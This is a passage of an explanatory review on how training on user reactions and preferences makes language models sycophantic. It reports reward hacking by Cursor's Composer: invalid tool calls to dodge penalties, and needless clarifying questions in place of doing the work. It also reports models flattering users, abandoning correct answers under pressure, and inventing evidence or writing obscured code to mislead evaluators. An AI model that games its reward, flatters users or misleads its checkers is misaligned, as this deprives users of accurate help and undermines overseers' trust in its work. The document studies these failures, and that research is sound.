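Users immediately began complaining and posted examples of unearned praise, including one in which ChatGPT said that a café selling soggy cereal "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the outcry to OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical, so the wider public may not have disliked what the A/B testers had liked. A person can also enjoy being called a genius in a private conversation but find the same praise absurd in a stranger's screenshot. OpenAI did not report in either of its accounts whether thumbs-up clicks fell after the full release.

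It is also unknown how much less accurate the update made ChatGPT. Its faults were mostly failures of judgement, such as endorsing a bad plan, and the good results in mathematics and coding suggest that its performance did not collapse overall. OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

### Cursor's coding models

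Software gives users more chances to discover an error, because they run the code. Cursor has used their reactions to train two models. The simpler one, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with these values: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

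0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by speaking up only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the size of a suggestion, among other things.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions probably stayed about the same. The improvement came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. That helps people concentrate, but it doesn't show that the accepted code contained fewer bugs.

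The other model, Composer, is an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens from Composer's work with users, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It releases the new version if tests show no significant regressions. A full round takes about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that in an A/B test Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. It gives no margins of error, and faster responses could account for some of the drop in complaints.

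Whether a programmer keeps an edit is a better sign of accuracy than a heart reaction, since programmers usually remove code that visibly fails. But they also keep code with hidden faults, and Cursor's training leaves little time for those faults to emerge because most of the feedback arrives within an hour of the edit.

Composer learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. One involved invalid tool calls, such as malformed commands to read a file. Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, and Composer began to produce them on tasks that were too hard for it. The effect of the rewards on training is enough to explain this, although Jackson and colleagues describe it as deliberate. Serious attempts at hard tasks usually failed and received a negative reward, so training made them less likely. Invalid calls received no reward, positive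 or negative, so training never made them less likely, and they gained some of the probability that serious attempts lost. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other fault was that Composer began asking clarifying questions when an edit was risky, which was harder to spot because it seemed polite. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and an edit it didn't make could not count against it. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made it better to stop asking and write the code. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

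Tab and Composer could both avoid a penalty by doing nothing. Tab is meant to do this, since the programmer carries on typing, but when Composer does nothing, the user's task doesn't get done. The share of surviving edits might not have revealed the problem either, because a larger share will survive if a model attempts only safe edits.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch in live training than in simulation, because users who are trying to get something done won't put up with it. If the reward truly captures what users want, they write, then raising it makes the model better by definition. This is a fair argument for faults that users notice, but it doesn't cover faults that they never notice or that they enjoy.

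The effects of frequent rounds also add up. In the simple model of tuning with a KL penalty, each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(λr). If every round measures the penalty from the latest version rather than the original, ten rounds at λ = 1 have the same effect as one round at λ = 10. Small steps can therefore carry a policy past the point where accuracy starts to fall if users keep rewarding the same fault. Cursor's tests before each release give some protection if they compare the new version with one from well before the last round.

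### Two warnings from 2026

A different team at Meta has since decided not to train directly on predicted reactions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters for users to chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict several reactions, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user would write again within ten minutes. They judged these models unsuitable as rewards for reinforcement learning because of four biases:

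- Users tend to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. This is the same bias that taught Meta AI to say goodbye.
- They skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the prediction favours long answers over questions.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions varies between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. A model can score well by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the reply.
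- The predictions depend too much on how happy the user already was in earlier turns.

Nie and colleagues still use two of the predictions, whether a user will give a thumbs-up and whether they will write again, to help rank candidate answers for the model to imitate. This is gentler than reinforcement learning, but it also selects for what users reward.

Their main reward, which came from trained annotators, could also fail. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high. In the A/B test, however, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now aims to keep that rate below 65%. A limit like this is a practical way to decide when to stop tuning, but Nie and colleagues based theirs on engagement, so it doesn't necessarily protect accuracy.

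They published some accuracy scores for the last version before the public launch. It scored 50.5% on a set of hard mathematics problems, against 68.0% for Meta's general-purpose model of the same size, and 79.5% against 83.6% on a broad test of knowledge. Public reactions can hardly have caused the gap, since training up to then had relied mainly on annotators and internal testers. But the scores show how much accuracy a developer may be willing to give up for a more engaging product.

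OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) warns that a reward for style can affect answers it wasn't applied to. OpenAI's models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. During training, however, the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without the personality, although the reward applied only to answers with it. Some of the model's answers that mentioned goblins then ended up in the training data for later models.

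The reward in that case didn't come from users, but the result is relevant to Meta's use of heart reactions. It suggests that if a developer rewarded warmth only in companionship chats, the model might also become warmer in answers about medicine or tax. User complaints that the model was oddly overfamiliar did contribute to the discovery, by leading OpenAI to investigate its verbal habits.

### How the faults came to light

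| Product | Main source of the reward in question | What went wrong | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Hearts | Needless farewells, fewer questions, lower helpfulness score | Researchers read and counted replies |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Thumbs clicks, added to other rewards | Sycophancy | Testers' unease before release, users' complaints after it |
| Cursor's Composer | Reactions to its work | Broken tool calls, too many questions | Monitoring of the editing rate, for the questions |
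| Meta's characters, version 12 | Annotators' preferences | Less use per active user | An A/B test |

How often a model asks clarifying questions depends heavily on the details of the reward. Training on hearts halved the number of follow-up questions, while training on edits made Composer ask too many. Neither reward measured whether a question was useful, which depends on what the user has left unclear.

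A/B tests exposed the fault in version 12 because it made people use that version less. The GPT-4o update passed the same kind of test because people liked the answers that contained its fault. A longer or larger test would have measured more precisely how much people liked them, but it would not have shown that some of the praise was undeserved. Users' written comments were more informative. A thumbs-up on the answer about the soggy cereal café would have counted in the update's favour, whereas OpenAI learned exactly what was wrong with the answer from a public complaint about it.

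OpenAI has also changed how it describes success. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for". That measure would be much closer to accuracy, if OpenAI can measure it. The statement says OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and daily return was one of the measures on which the sycophantic update had done best. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

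## Experiments on which answers people rate highly

Each new version of a live product differs from the last in many ways, so it is hard to tell why people liked it. An experimenter can instead vary one feature of an answer and ask people to rate the result. Under the covariance rule, training on such ratings raises accuracy only while people rate correct answers above wrong ones.

### Four versions of one assistant

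In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing only its instructions. The default version had no special instructions. The "objective" version had to put accuracy before agreement and keep its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. The "soft-sycophantic" version had to affirm the user before gently raising any concern. The "hard-sycophantic" version had to defer to the user even when it had better information.

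To measure accuracy under pressure, the researchers had each version answer questions from TruthfulQA while a user repeatedly argued for a different answer. Separately, 200 people in the US each talked with one of the versions about three policy proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, participants rated from 1 to 5 how respectfully the assistant had treated their viewpoint, how much they trusted its information and reasoning, and how satisfied they were.

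| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Accuracy without pressure (MMLU-Pro) | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 53.0% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | 54.3% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 53.6% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 53.6% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The instructions hardly affected what the model could answer when unchallenged, but they strongly affected whether it stuck to its answer. The version that was best at sticking to its answer got the lowest scores, and people trusted it about half a point less than the default.

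However, neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on any of the three measures, even though the hard-sycophantic version was 51 points less accurate under pressure. One reason may be that the default was already agreeable. On a set of questions where 50% would be neutral, it sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version. The default's average satisfaction score of 4.41 out of 5 also left little room for improvement, and with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference.

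The accuracy gap depends on how hard the user pushes. In a milder test, where the user only questioned the model's answer, the hard-sycophantic version made a wrong change in 15.4% of cases and the objective version in 4.2%.

All four versions changed people's opinions about equally often, in 36–39% of discussions. But people were less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the default. The overall test for differences in lost confidence narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. On contested policy questions, some loss of confidence may be a sign that the discussion was useful.

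In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They asked one of the four versions for feedback at least twice and revised each draft. A language model that was not told which version had given the feedback then graded the drafts from 0 to 5. The average gain was 0.34 points with the objective version, 0.29 with the default, 0.32 with the soft-sycophantic version and 0.24 with the hard-sycophantic one. After Naveed and Fain adjusted for the quality of the first drafts, the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

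This is weak evidence that sycophancy doesn't harm people's work. The confidence intervals allow for differences of about 0.15 points, half the average gain, and the emails were easy. All four versions also had the same extra instructions to point out problems with the draft, which probably made them more alike.

### Accuracy or manner

The people in the policy discussions may not have disliked accuracy. The question of whether governments should ban single-use plastics has no single correct answer, and the accuracy figures come from a separate test that these people never saw. They experienced the objective version's manner. Its instructions also told it to "push back directly", skip unnecessary praise, keep its answers brief and point out flawed assumptions even when nobody had asked. The sycophantic versions were told to be warm and validating. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't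 separate people's reaction to disagreement from their reaction to how the assistant expressed it.

If people dislike only the bluntness of an accurate model, a developer can teach it tact, and user feedback will then stop penalising its accuracy. Tact won't help much if people dislike being contradicted, however politely. Finding out which they dislike requires an experiment that varies an answer's content and tone independently.

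### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments, including one on which answers people rate highly, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. The experiments had 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all four, other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. They then wrote to the other person in the conflict and answered questions on a seven-point scale.

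In the experiment that separated content from tone, replies on each side were either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. People scored replies that took their side 0.64 points higher on quality, and tone made no significant difference to the score. Agreement can therefore earn better ratings without added warmth. But the experiment didn't include a deliberately blunt reply, so bluntness could still explain Naveed and Fain's result. People may also take a judgement on their own conduct more personally than a factual correction.

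In the third experiment in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. One version of the model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. People rated the supportive version's quality 0.46 points higher, trusted it 8–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

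The reported margin of error suggests that scores on the seven-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If they followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a gap of 0.46 means that a randomly chosen score for the supportive version would be higher than one for the critical version about 59% of the time. In the earlier theoretical example, a preference of about that size was enough for strong tuning to make the policy agree with false beliefs almost always.

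These results show more about agreement than about accuracy. In the imagined conflicts, the Reddit verdict provides an outside standard, though a weaker one than an answer key. The real conflicts had no such standard. Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, and the model took its assigned side regardless of what the user wrote. Some users were surely in the right, so for them the critical version was the inaccurate one.

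The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The gap in ratings therefore combines any bonus for support with any penalty for criticism. Naveed and Fain's results suggest that the penalty matters more, since extra flattery didn't raise their assistant's ratings and pushing back lowered them a lot. Training on such ratings would tend to make corrections rarer in either case.

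### How agreement changes the rater

The supportive replies had a larger effect on people's judgement than on their ratings. On the seven-point scale, people who received them felt more in the right by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined conflicts and by 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. In an exploratory analysis, 50% of their letters to the other person contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 75% of letters from people who had received critical replies.

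The assistant had changed participants before they rated it, as in Carroll and colleagues' theory. Participants often described the sycophantic versions as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI trusted the source less and rated the replies lower, but the replies changed their judgement just as much.

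The supportive replies were also realistic. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 widely used models 2,000 posts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models' replies supported the poster in 51% of cases.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

People can also rate a wrong answer highly because they miss the error. The best-known experiment on this is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which, unlike the others, trained its models. A small model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. A second model wrote programs, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run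 their own tests. Evaluators earned more when their verdict was correct.

The researchers trained the story model in two ways, using a reward model based either on people's verdicts on similar arguments or on votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate how the evaluators checked programs. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved their answers more often.

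| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, people's verdicts | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540), but the trained models' errors were harder to find. The story model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The trained model's programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%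 of the benchmark's tests but often failed the evaluator's first test.

In the setting based on people's verdicts, evaluators were wrong 42.9% of the time before training and 58.5% after. About half of the model's answers were probably correct. If so, an error rate above 50% means evaluators approved wrong answers more often than right ones. The covariance between approval and accuracy would then have changed from positive to negative during training, which is possible under the theory.

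### The dispute over that experiment

Later work casts doubt on whether normal training would produce such a model. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut each story so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The code also never gave the reward model any of the story. The model in training could therefore learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the resulting model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

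They then reran the setting based on Chatbot Arena votes with a newer model, the full stories and room to reason. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they gave the newer model the shortened stories, although accuracy stayed close to guessing. The original result may therefore have depended on the older model too. They didn't rerun the setting based on people's verdicts or repeat the tests with human evaluators. For the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

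Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They say such cuts are common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The second point reasonably describes many users. But a product's users normally give the model the document they are asking about, so the model at least has a chance to answer correctly.

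The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it weakens the evidence about raters much less. Careful, well-motivated people who had the story in front of them approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers, regardless of how those answers came about. Chandna and colleagues regard the general danger as clearly real when developers train on user feedback, which Carroll had studied with Williams. Their doubts are about training on paid annotators' ratings.

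### Votes on comparison sites

On comparison sites, people rate answers to questions they wrote themselves, as a product's users do. On Search Arena, part of Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous chatbots with web search and voted for the better answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes collected over seven weeks. They added terms to the Bradley–Terry model for differences between the two answers, such as length or number of citations, and estimated how strongly each difference was associated with winning.

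Answers with more citations tended to win. The coefficient was 0.209, so a one-unit advantage on the normalised scale gives an otherwise evenly matched answer about a 55% chance of winning. Longer answers also tended to win, with a coefficient of 0.334, or about a 58% chance. The effect of length was less than half as large on simple factual questions.

Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare claims with the cited pages in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported the claim were associated with higher ratings (coefficient 0.29), and irrelevant citations almost as strongly (0.27). Voters seem to have rewarded the presence of a citation without opening it. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

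These are correlations, and an answer with many citations may be better in ways the analysis didn't measure. The number of citations also didn't fully determine how people voted. The three most successful models all reason before answering, even though such models cited fewer sources than similar models that don't.

Another of their experiments provides some evidence that votes track accuracy. They compared two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with web search and one without, and hid the search version's citations. People had no significant preference overall, but on factual questions they preferred the version with search. They must have been responding to the search version's text, which typically contained more exact figures, names and dates. This is encouraging if the details are true, but invented statistics also impressed Wen and colleagues' evaluators.

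Site operators can correct for some of these biases. *RSI Arena* (2026), which also collects votes comparing models, estimates how much voters favour longer and more heavily formatted answers and removes that advantage from its main ratings. Arena.ai's leaderboard has used such a correction by default since May 2025. The method works for features that a program can count, but it may also remove some deserved credit, since an answer can be longer because it is more complete. The correction doesn't account for errors that voters miss, and *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that preference votes put only weak pressure on models to be factually correct.

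### What people say they want

When asked directly what they want from AI, 49% of respondents to an international survey mentioned truthfulness (Coelho and Hale, 2026, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*). The next most common answer, a category covering helpfulness, friendship and love, came up in 23% of cases. The trait people most often rejected, at 18%, was influencing users' opinions, which included bias.

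It is easy to praise truthfulness in a survey, so some of these people might still prefer flattery in practice. But their answers can be consistent with the ratings, because someone who sincerely wants the truth can give a high score to an assistant that agrees with them, believing that it is telling the truth. This seems to have happened with the participants who called a sycophantic model "objective" and the evaluators who approved invented evidence. In the same survey, 22% asked for politeness, and that wish may partly explain the low scores for Naveed and Fain's objective assistant.

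Some users notice flattery and resent it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found the constant praise irritating, and some had stopped trusting the answers. By a rough keyword count, about 9% of the discussion expressed serious concerns, such as that ChatGPT would endorse harmful thoughts or bad decisions.

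One of these users pitched deliberately weak business ideas to the chatbot and found that it supported them all. Others asked the same question in different ways to see whether the answer changed, or compared the chatbot's answers with those of other chatbots. These checks take effort and usually more than one conversation, whereas the experiments mostly collected ratings after a single reply or a short chat. People who rated a chatbot over months might rate sycophantic answers less highly.

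The Reddit study can't show how common such users are, because Noshin and colleagues searched for posts with words related to flattery. They also found people who wanted affirmation, often because they were isolated, ill or recovering from trauma. A developer who averaged feedback from both groups could produce a model that suits neither.

Even if the resentful users were a majority, training on their complaints might not make a model more accurate. They could most easily spot stock praise, such as "Perfect" or "Excellent" at the start of a reply, so the training could remove those words while the model still agreed with users. Cheng and colleagues' neutral replies had little of the warmth that makes flattery easy to notice, but when they took the user's side they changed people's judgement as much as the warm ones did.

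## Tracing sycophancy through the stages of training

People rate agreement highly, but this doesn't prove that their ratings made chatbots agreeable, because a model learns from much other material first. Developers usually build a chatbot in stages. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches the model to imitate example answers. Preference training, by RLHF or a method such as DPO, comes next, and some developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. A few developers publish the model's parameters after each stage, so outsiders can test these checkpoints.

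### The usual explanation

Researchers have mostly attributed sycophancy to preference training, often citing *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The study used 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a logistic regression estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choice. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer they chose. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

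"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" reports that some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased when answers were optimised against the reward model used to train Claude 2. It also reports sycophancy in all five assistants tested. All five had already been trained on human feedback, so the tests couldn't show whether the models were sycophantic before that training.

Agreeing with a user is often right, which makes preference data harder to analyze. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a grader to judge both whether answers agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. For each dataset, they calculated how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus how often it agreed less. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in votes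 from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set of comparisons by annotators in five countries. Gaps were often large where the user was right, so part of the apparent preference for agreement is a preference for correct answers.

Chatbot Arena's voters most resemble a product's users, and their votes show a worrying exception for users' invalid claims about morality or relationships. The gap for these claims was 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in the Anthropic dataset and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This fits the conjecture that people who wrote the prompt are more biased towards agreement. However, the two answers on Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, and the more agreeable model may be better in other ways.

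### Nine comparisons

*Don't Blame The Preferences* tested the usual explanation by running three benchmarks on the published checkpoints of three small open models: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion).

- SycEval uses 500 mathematical and 500 medical questions. Whenever the model answers correctly, another model argues for a wrong answer, using a bare assertion, a claim of expertise, an explanation or an invented journal article. Each argument appears once as a reply and once as a note before the question in a new conversation. The score is how often a right answer becomes wrong.
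- In the opinion test, written by Perez and colleagues, a person describes their background and views, then asks the model's opinion on a question of philosophy, politics or language research. The score is how often the model takes the person's side, so 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT covers personal advice, Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and statements that rest on an assumption. A judge model marks whether each reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

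| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion test | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion test | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion test | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
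| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the model's score after SFT was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, the average rise was only 0.3 points.

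The 92% figure overstates the case, because a model that ignored the user would still score 50% on the opinion test, more than half of Tülu 3's score of 92.0%. Even counting only agreement above 50%, Tülu 3 had 83% of its later sycophancy before preference training.

The ELEPHANT averages also hide some large changes. After preference training, OLMo 3 more often validated the feelings of Reddit posters who were in the wrong (87.6%, up from 74.0%) but less often accepted their framing (70.5%, down from 87.7%). The average includes the first measure but not the second. It also excludes how often the models avoided giving these posters direct guidance, which rose by 18 points in OLMo 3 and 16 in Tülu 3.

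OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came in the last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. It isn't clear why.

### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

The same researchers then looked in the data for the source of the behaviour. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. For 450 of the opinion questions, they compared the activations for the answer that agreed with the user and the answer that disagreed, then averaged the differences to get a direction in the model's internal space. Adding this direction to the activations raised a judge's sycophancy score for the models' written replies from 23 to 50 out of 100 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tülu 3, but barely changed it in OLMo 3.

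*Don't Blame The Preferences* next measured how far each sample of training data lay in this direction. SFT data and preference data scored similarly on average, but the models had seen between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets. These results suggest that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

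This is weaker evidence than the benchmarks. One typical example from a top-scoring dataset is an arithmetic problem about Mr. Johnson taking his three children to the swimming pool, and another is a summary of a friendly email, though neither contains flattery. The researchers note that high-scoring examples tend to contain cheerful words and named people, so the direction may partly measure tone.

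Comparing averages also ignores the difference between the two answers in each pair, which DPO learns from. The preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, so the preference data did push the models towards this direction, regardless of the average score.

Preference training could also have influenced the SFT stage indirectly. Much of the SFT data was written by larger models that had been through preference training, and a small model that imitates them could pick up sycophancy that human ratings created. The researchers acknowledge that they can't trace this influence because the larger models' training recipes are secret.

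### Claims and objections

Studies of where sycophancy begins disagree partly because they measure different things. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five families on multiple-choice questions. They separated how firmly a model holds its answer from how far a user's claim moves it:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

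A claim's "push" is the amount by which it reduces the gap, and the model adopts the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a model gives Canberra 95% and Sydney 5%, a gap of 2.9. A claim for Sydney with a push of 2 leaves Canberra ahead. If the model had started at 70% and 30%, the gap would be 0.85 and the same claim would change the answer.

Every base model already shifted towards a claim placed before the question, and shifted further when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Later training stages made models hold their answers much more firmly, so they changed them less often, even though claims influenced them about as strongly as before. A low rate of changed answers can therefore reflect this firmness, which preserves wrong answers as well as right ones.

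The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. Released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. This tendency was already present after SFT. Preference training reduced it in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2, an earlier model from the OLMo series, it grew at every stage.

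Naming a wrong alternative was even more effective. Models that had been through SFT or later stages adopted it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly, and several gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones. This is a concern for self-distillation, which can turn such deference into lasting changes to the parameters.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, trace sycophancy to an even earlier stage. They tested 741 checkpoints of 30 models on short moral stories, including one about someone who bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, then compared how often the model abandoned it after the user disagreed and after a neutral remark. Most models were already more likely to abandon the verdict after disagreement before SFT. In OLMo 3, the gap between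 the two rates rose from 24 to 59 percentage points late in pretraining, when the developers added instruction-style data. These base models may have changed verdicts more often than Yao and colleagues' partly because they hadn't generated the first verdict.

Later training raised or lowered how often a model gave way, typically by about 11 points, but it largely determined which questions the model gave way on. For the standard chat version of OLMo 3, knowing which questions it gave way on after SFT removed 53% of the error in predicting which ones the final model would give way on, beyond what the final model's behaviour without pressure explained. Knowing the same thing after DPO removed 92%. Preference training may therefore have moved the failures to different questions even when the average is unchanged.

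### A model that DPO made more sycophantic

The clearest evidence that preference training increases sycophancy comes from OLMo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 ways. OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. Tülu 3's rate fell slightly.

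SycEval found a rise of only 3.3 points between the same two OLMo 3 checkpoints, probably because its arguments are more forceful than a bare "Are you sure?" They had already overturned 60.5% of the model's right answers before preference training, which left less room for an increase.

For nearly half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the developers labeled an answer from Qwen3-32B as preferred and one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as rejected, without comparing the two. The larger model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the rate of giving in reached 35%, and when they swapped the labels, it fell to 0.6%. DPO had trained OLMo 3 to resemble the larger model, including its tendency to back down.

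The preference pairs look harmless individually. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method ranked as most responsible for the sycophancy barely reduced it.

Six other training methods had much the same effect as DPO, including KTO, which Williams and colleagues used to train on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users might similarly prefer a more capable model's answers for good reasons, and training on their choices could pass on that model's sycophancy even if nobody had rewarded agreement. In that case, deleting flattering exchanges from the feedback wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

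### Whose preferences these were

Most of the preferences used to train these open models did not come from people. GPT-4.1 judged most of the remaining pairs for OLMo 3, a GPT model also judged the pairs for Tülu 3, and SmolLM3's developers built their pairs from Tülu 3's. *Don't Blame The Preferences* suggests that human preferences may contribute less to sycophancy than developers' choices of data. Its results weaken the claim that preference training is the main origin of sycophancy, but they provide little evidence about people who rate answers to their own questions.

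Each model also went through preference training only once, on a fixed set of pairs. A company that trains on live user reactions collects new reactions to each version and trains again. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, harmful behaviour grew over several such rounds. The GPT-4o update became conspicuously sycophantic when OpenAI added users' ratings to the training of a model that had already had preference training. Under the covariance rule, a little tuning can be harmless even if more of it is harmful.

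Sycophancy that begins early may make user feedback riskier, because tuning has more effect on behaviour that a model already shows fairly often. In the earlier case, where raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, tuning at λ = 3 raises the share of false beliefs a model agrees with from 1% to 3%, or from 50% to 77%.

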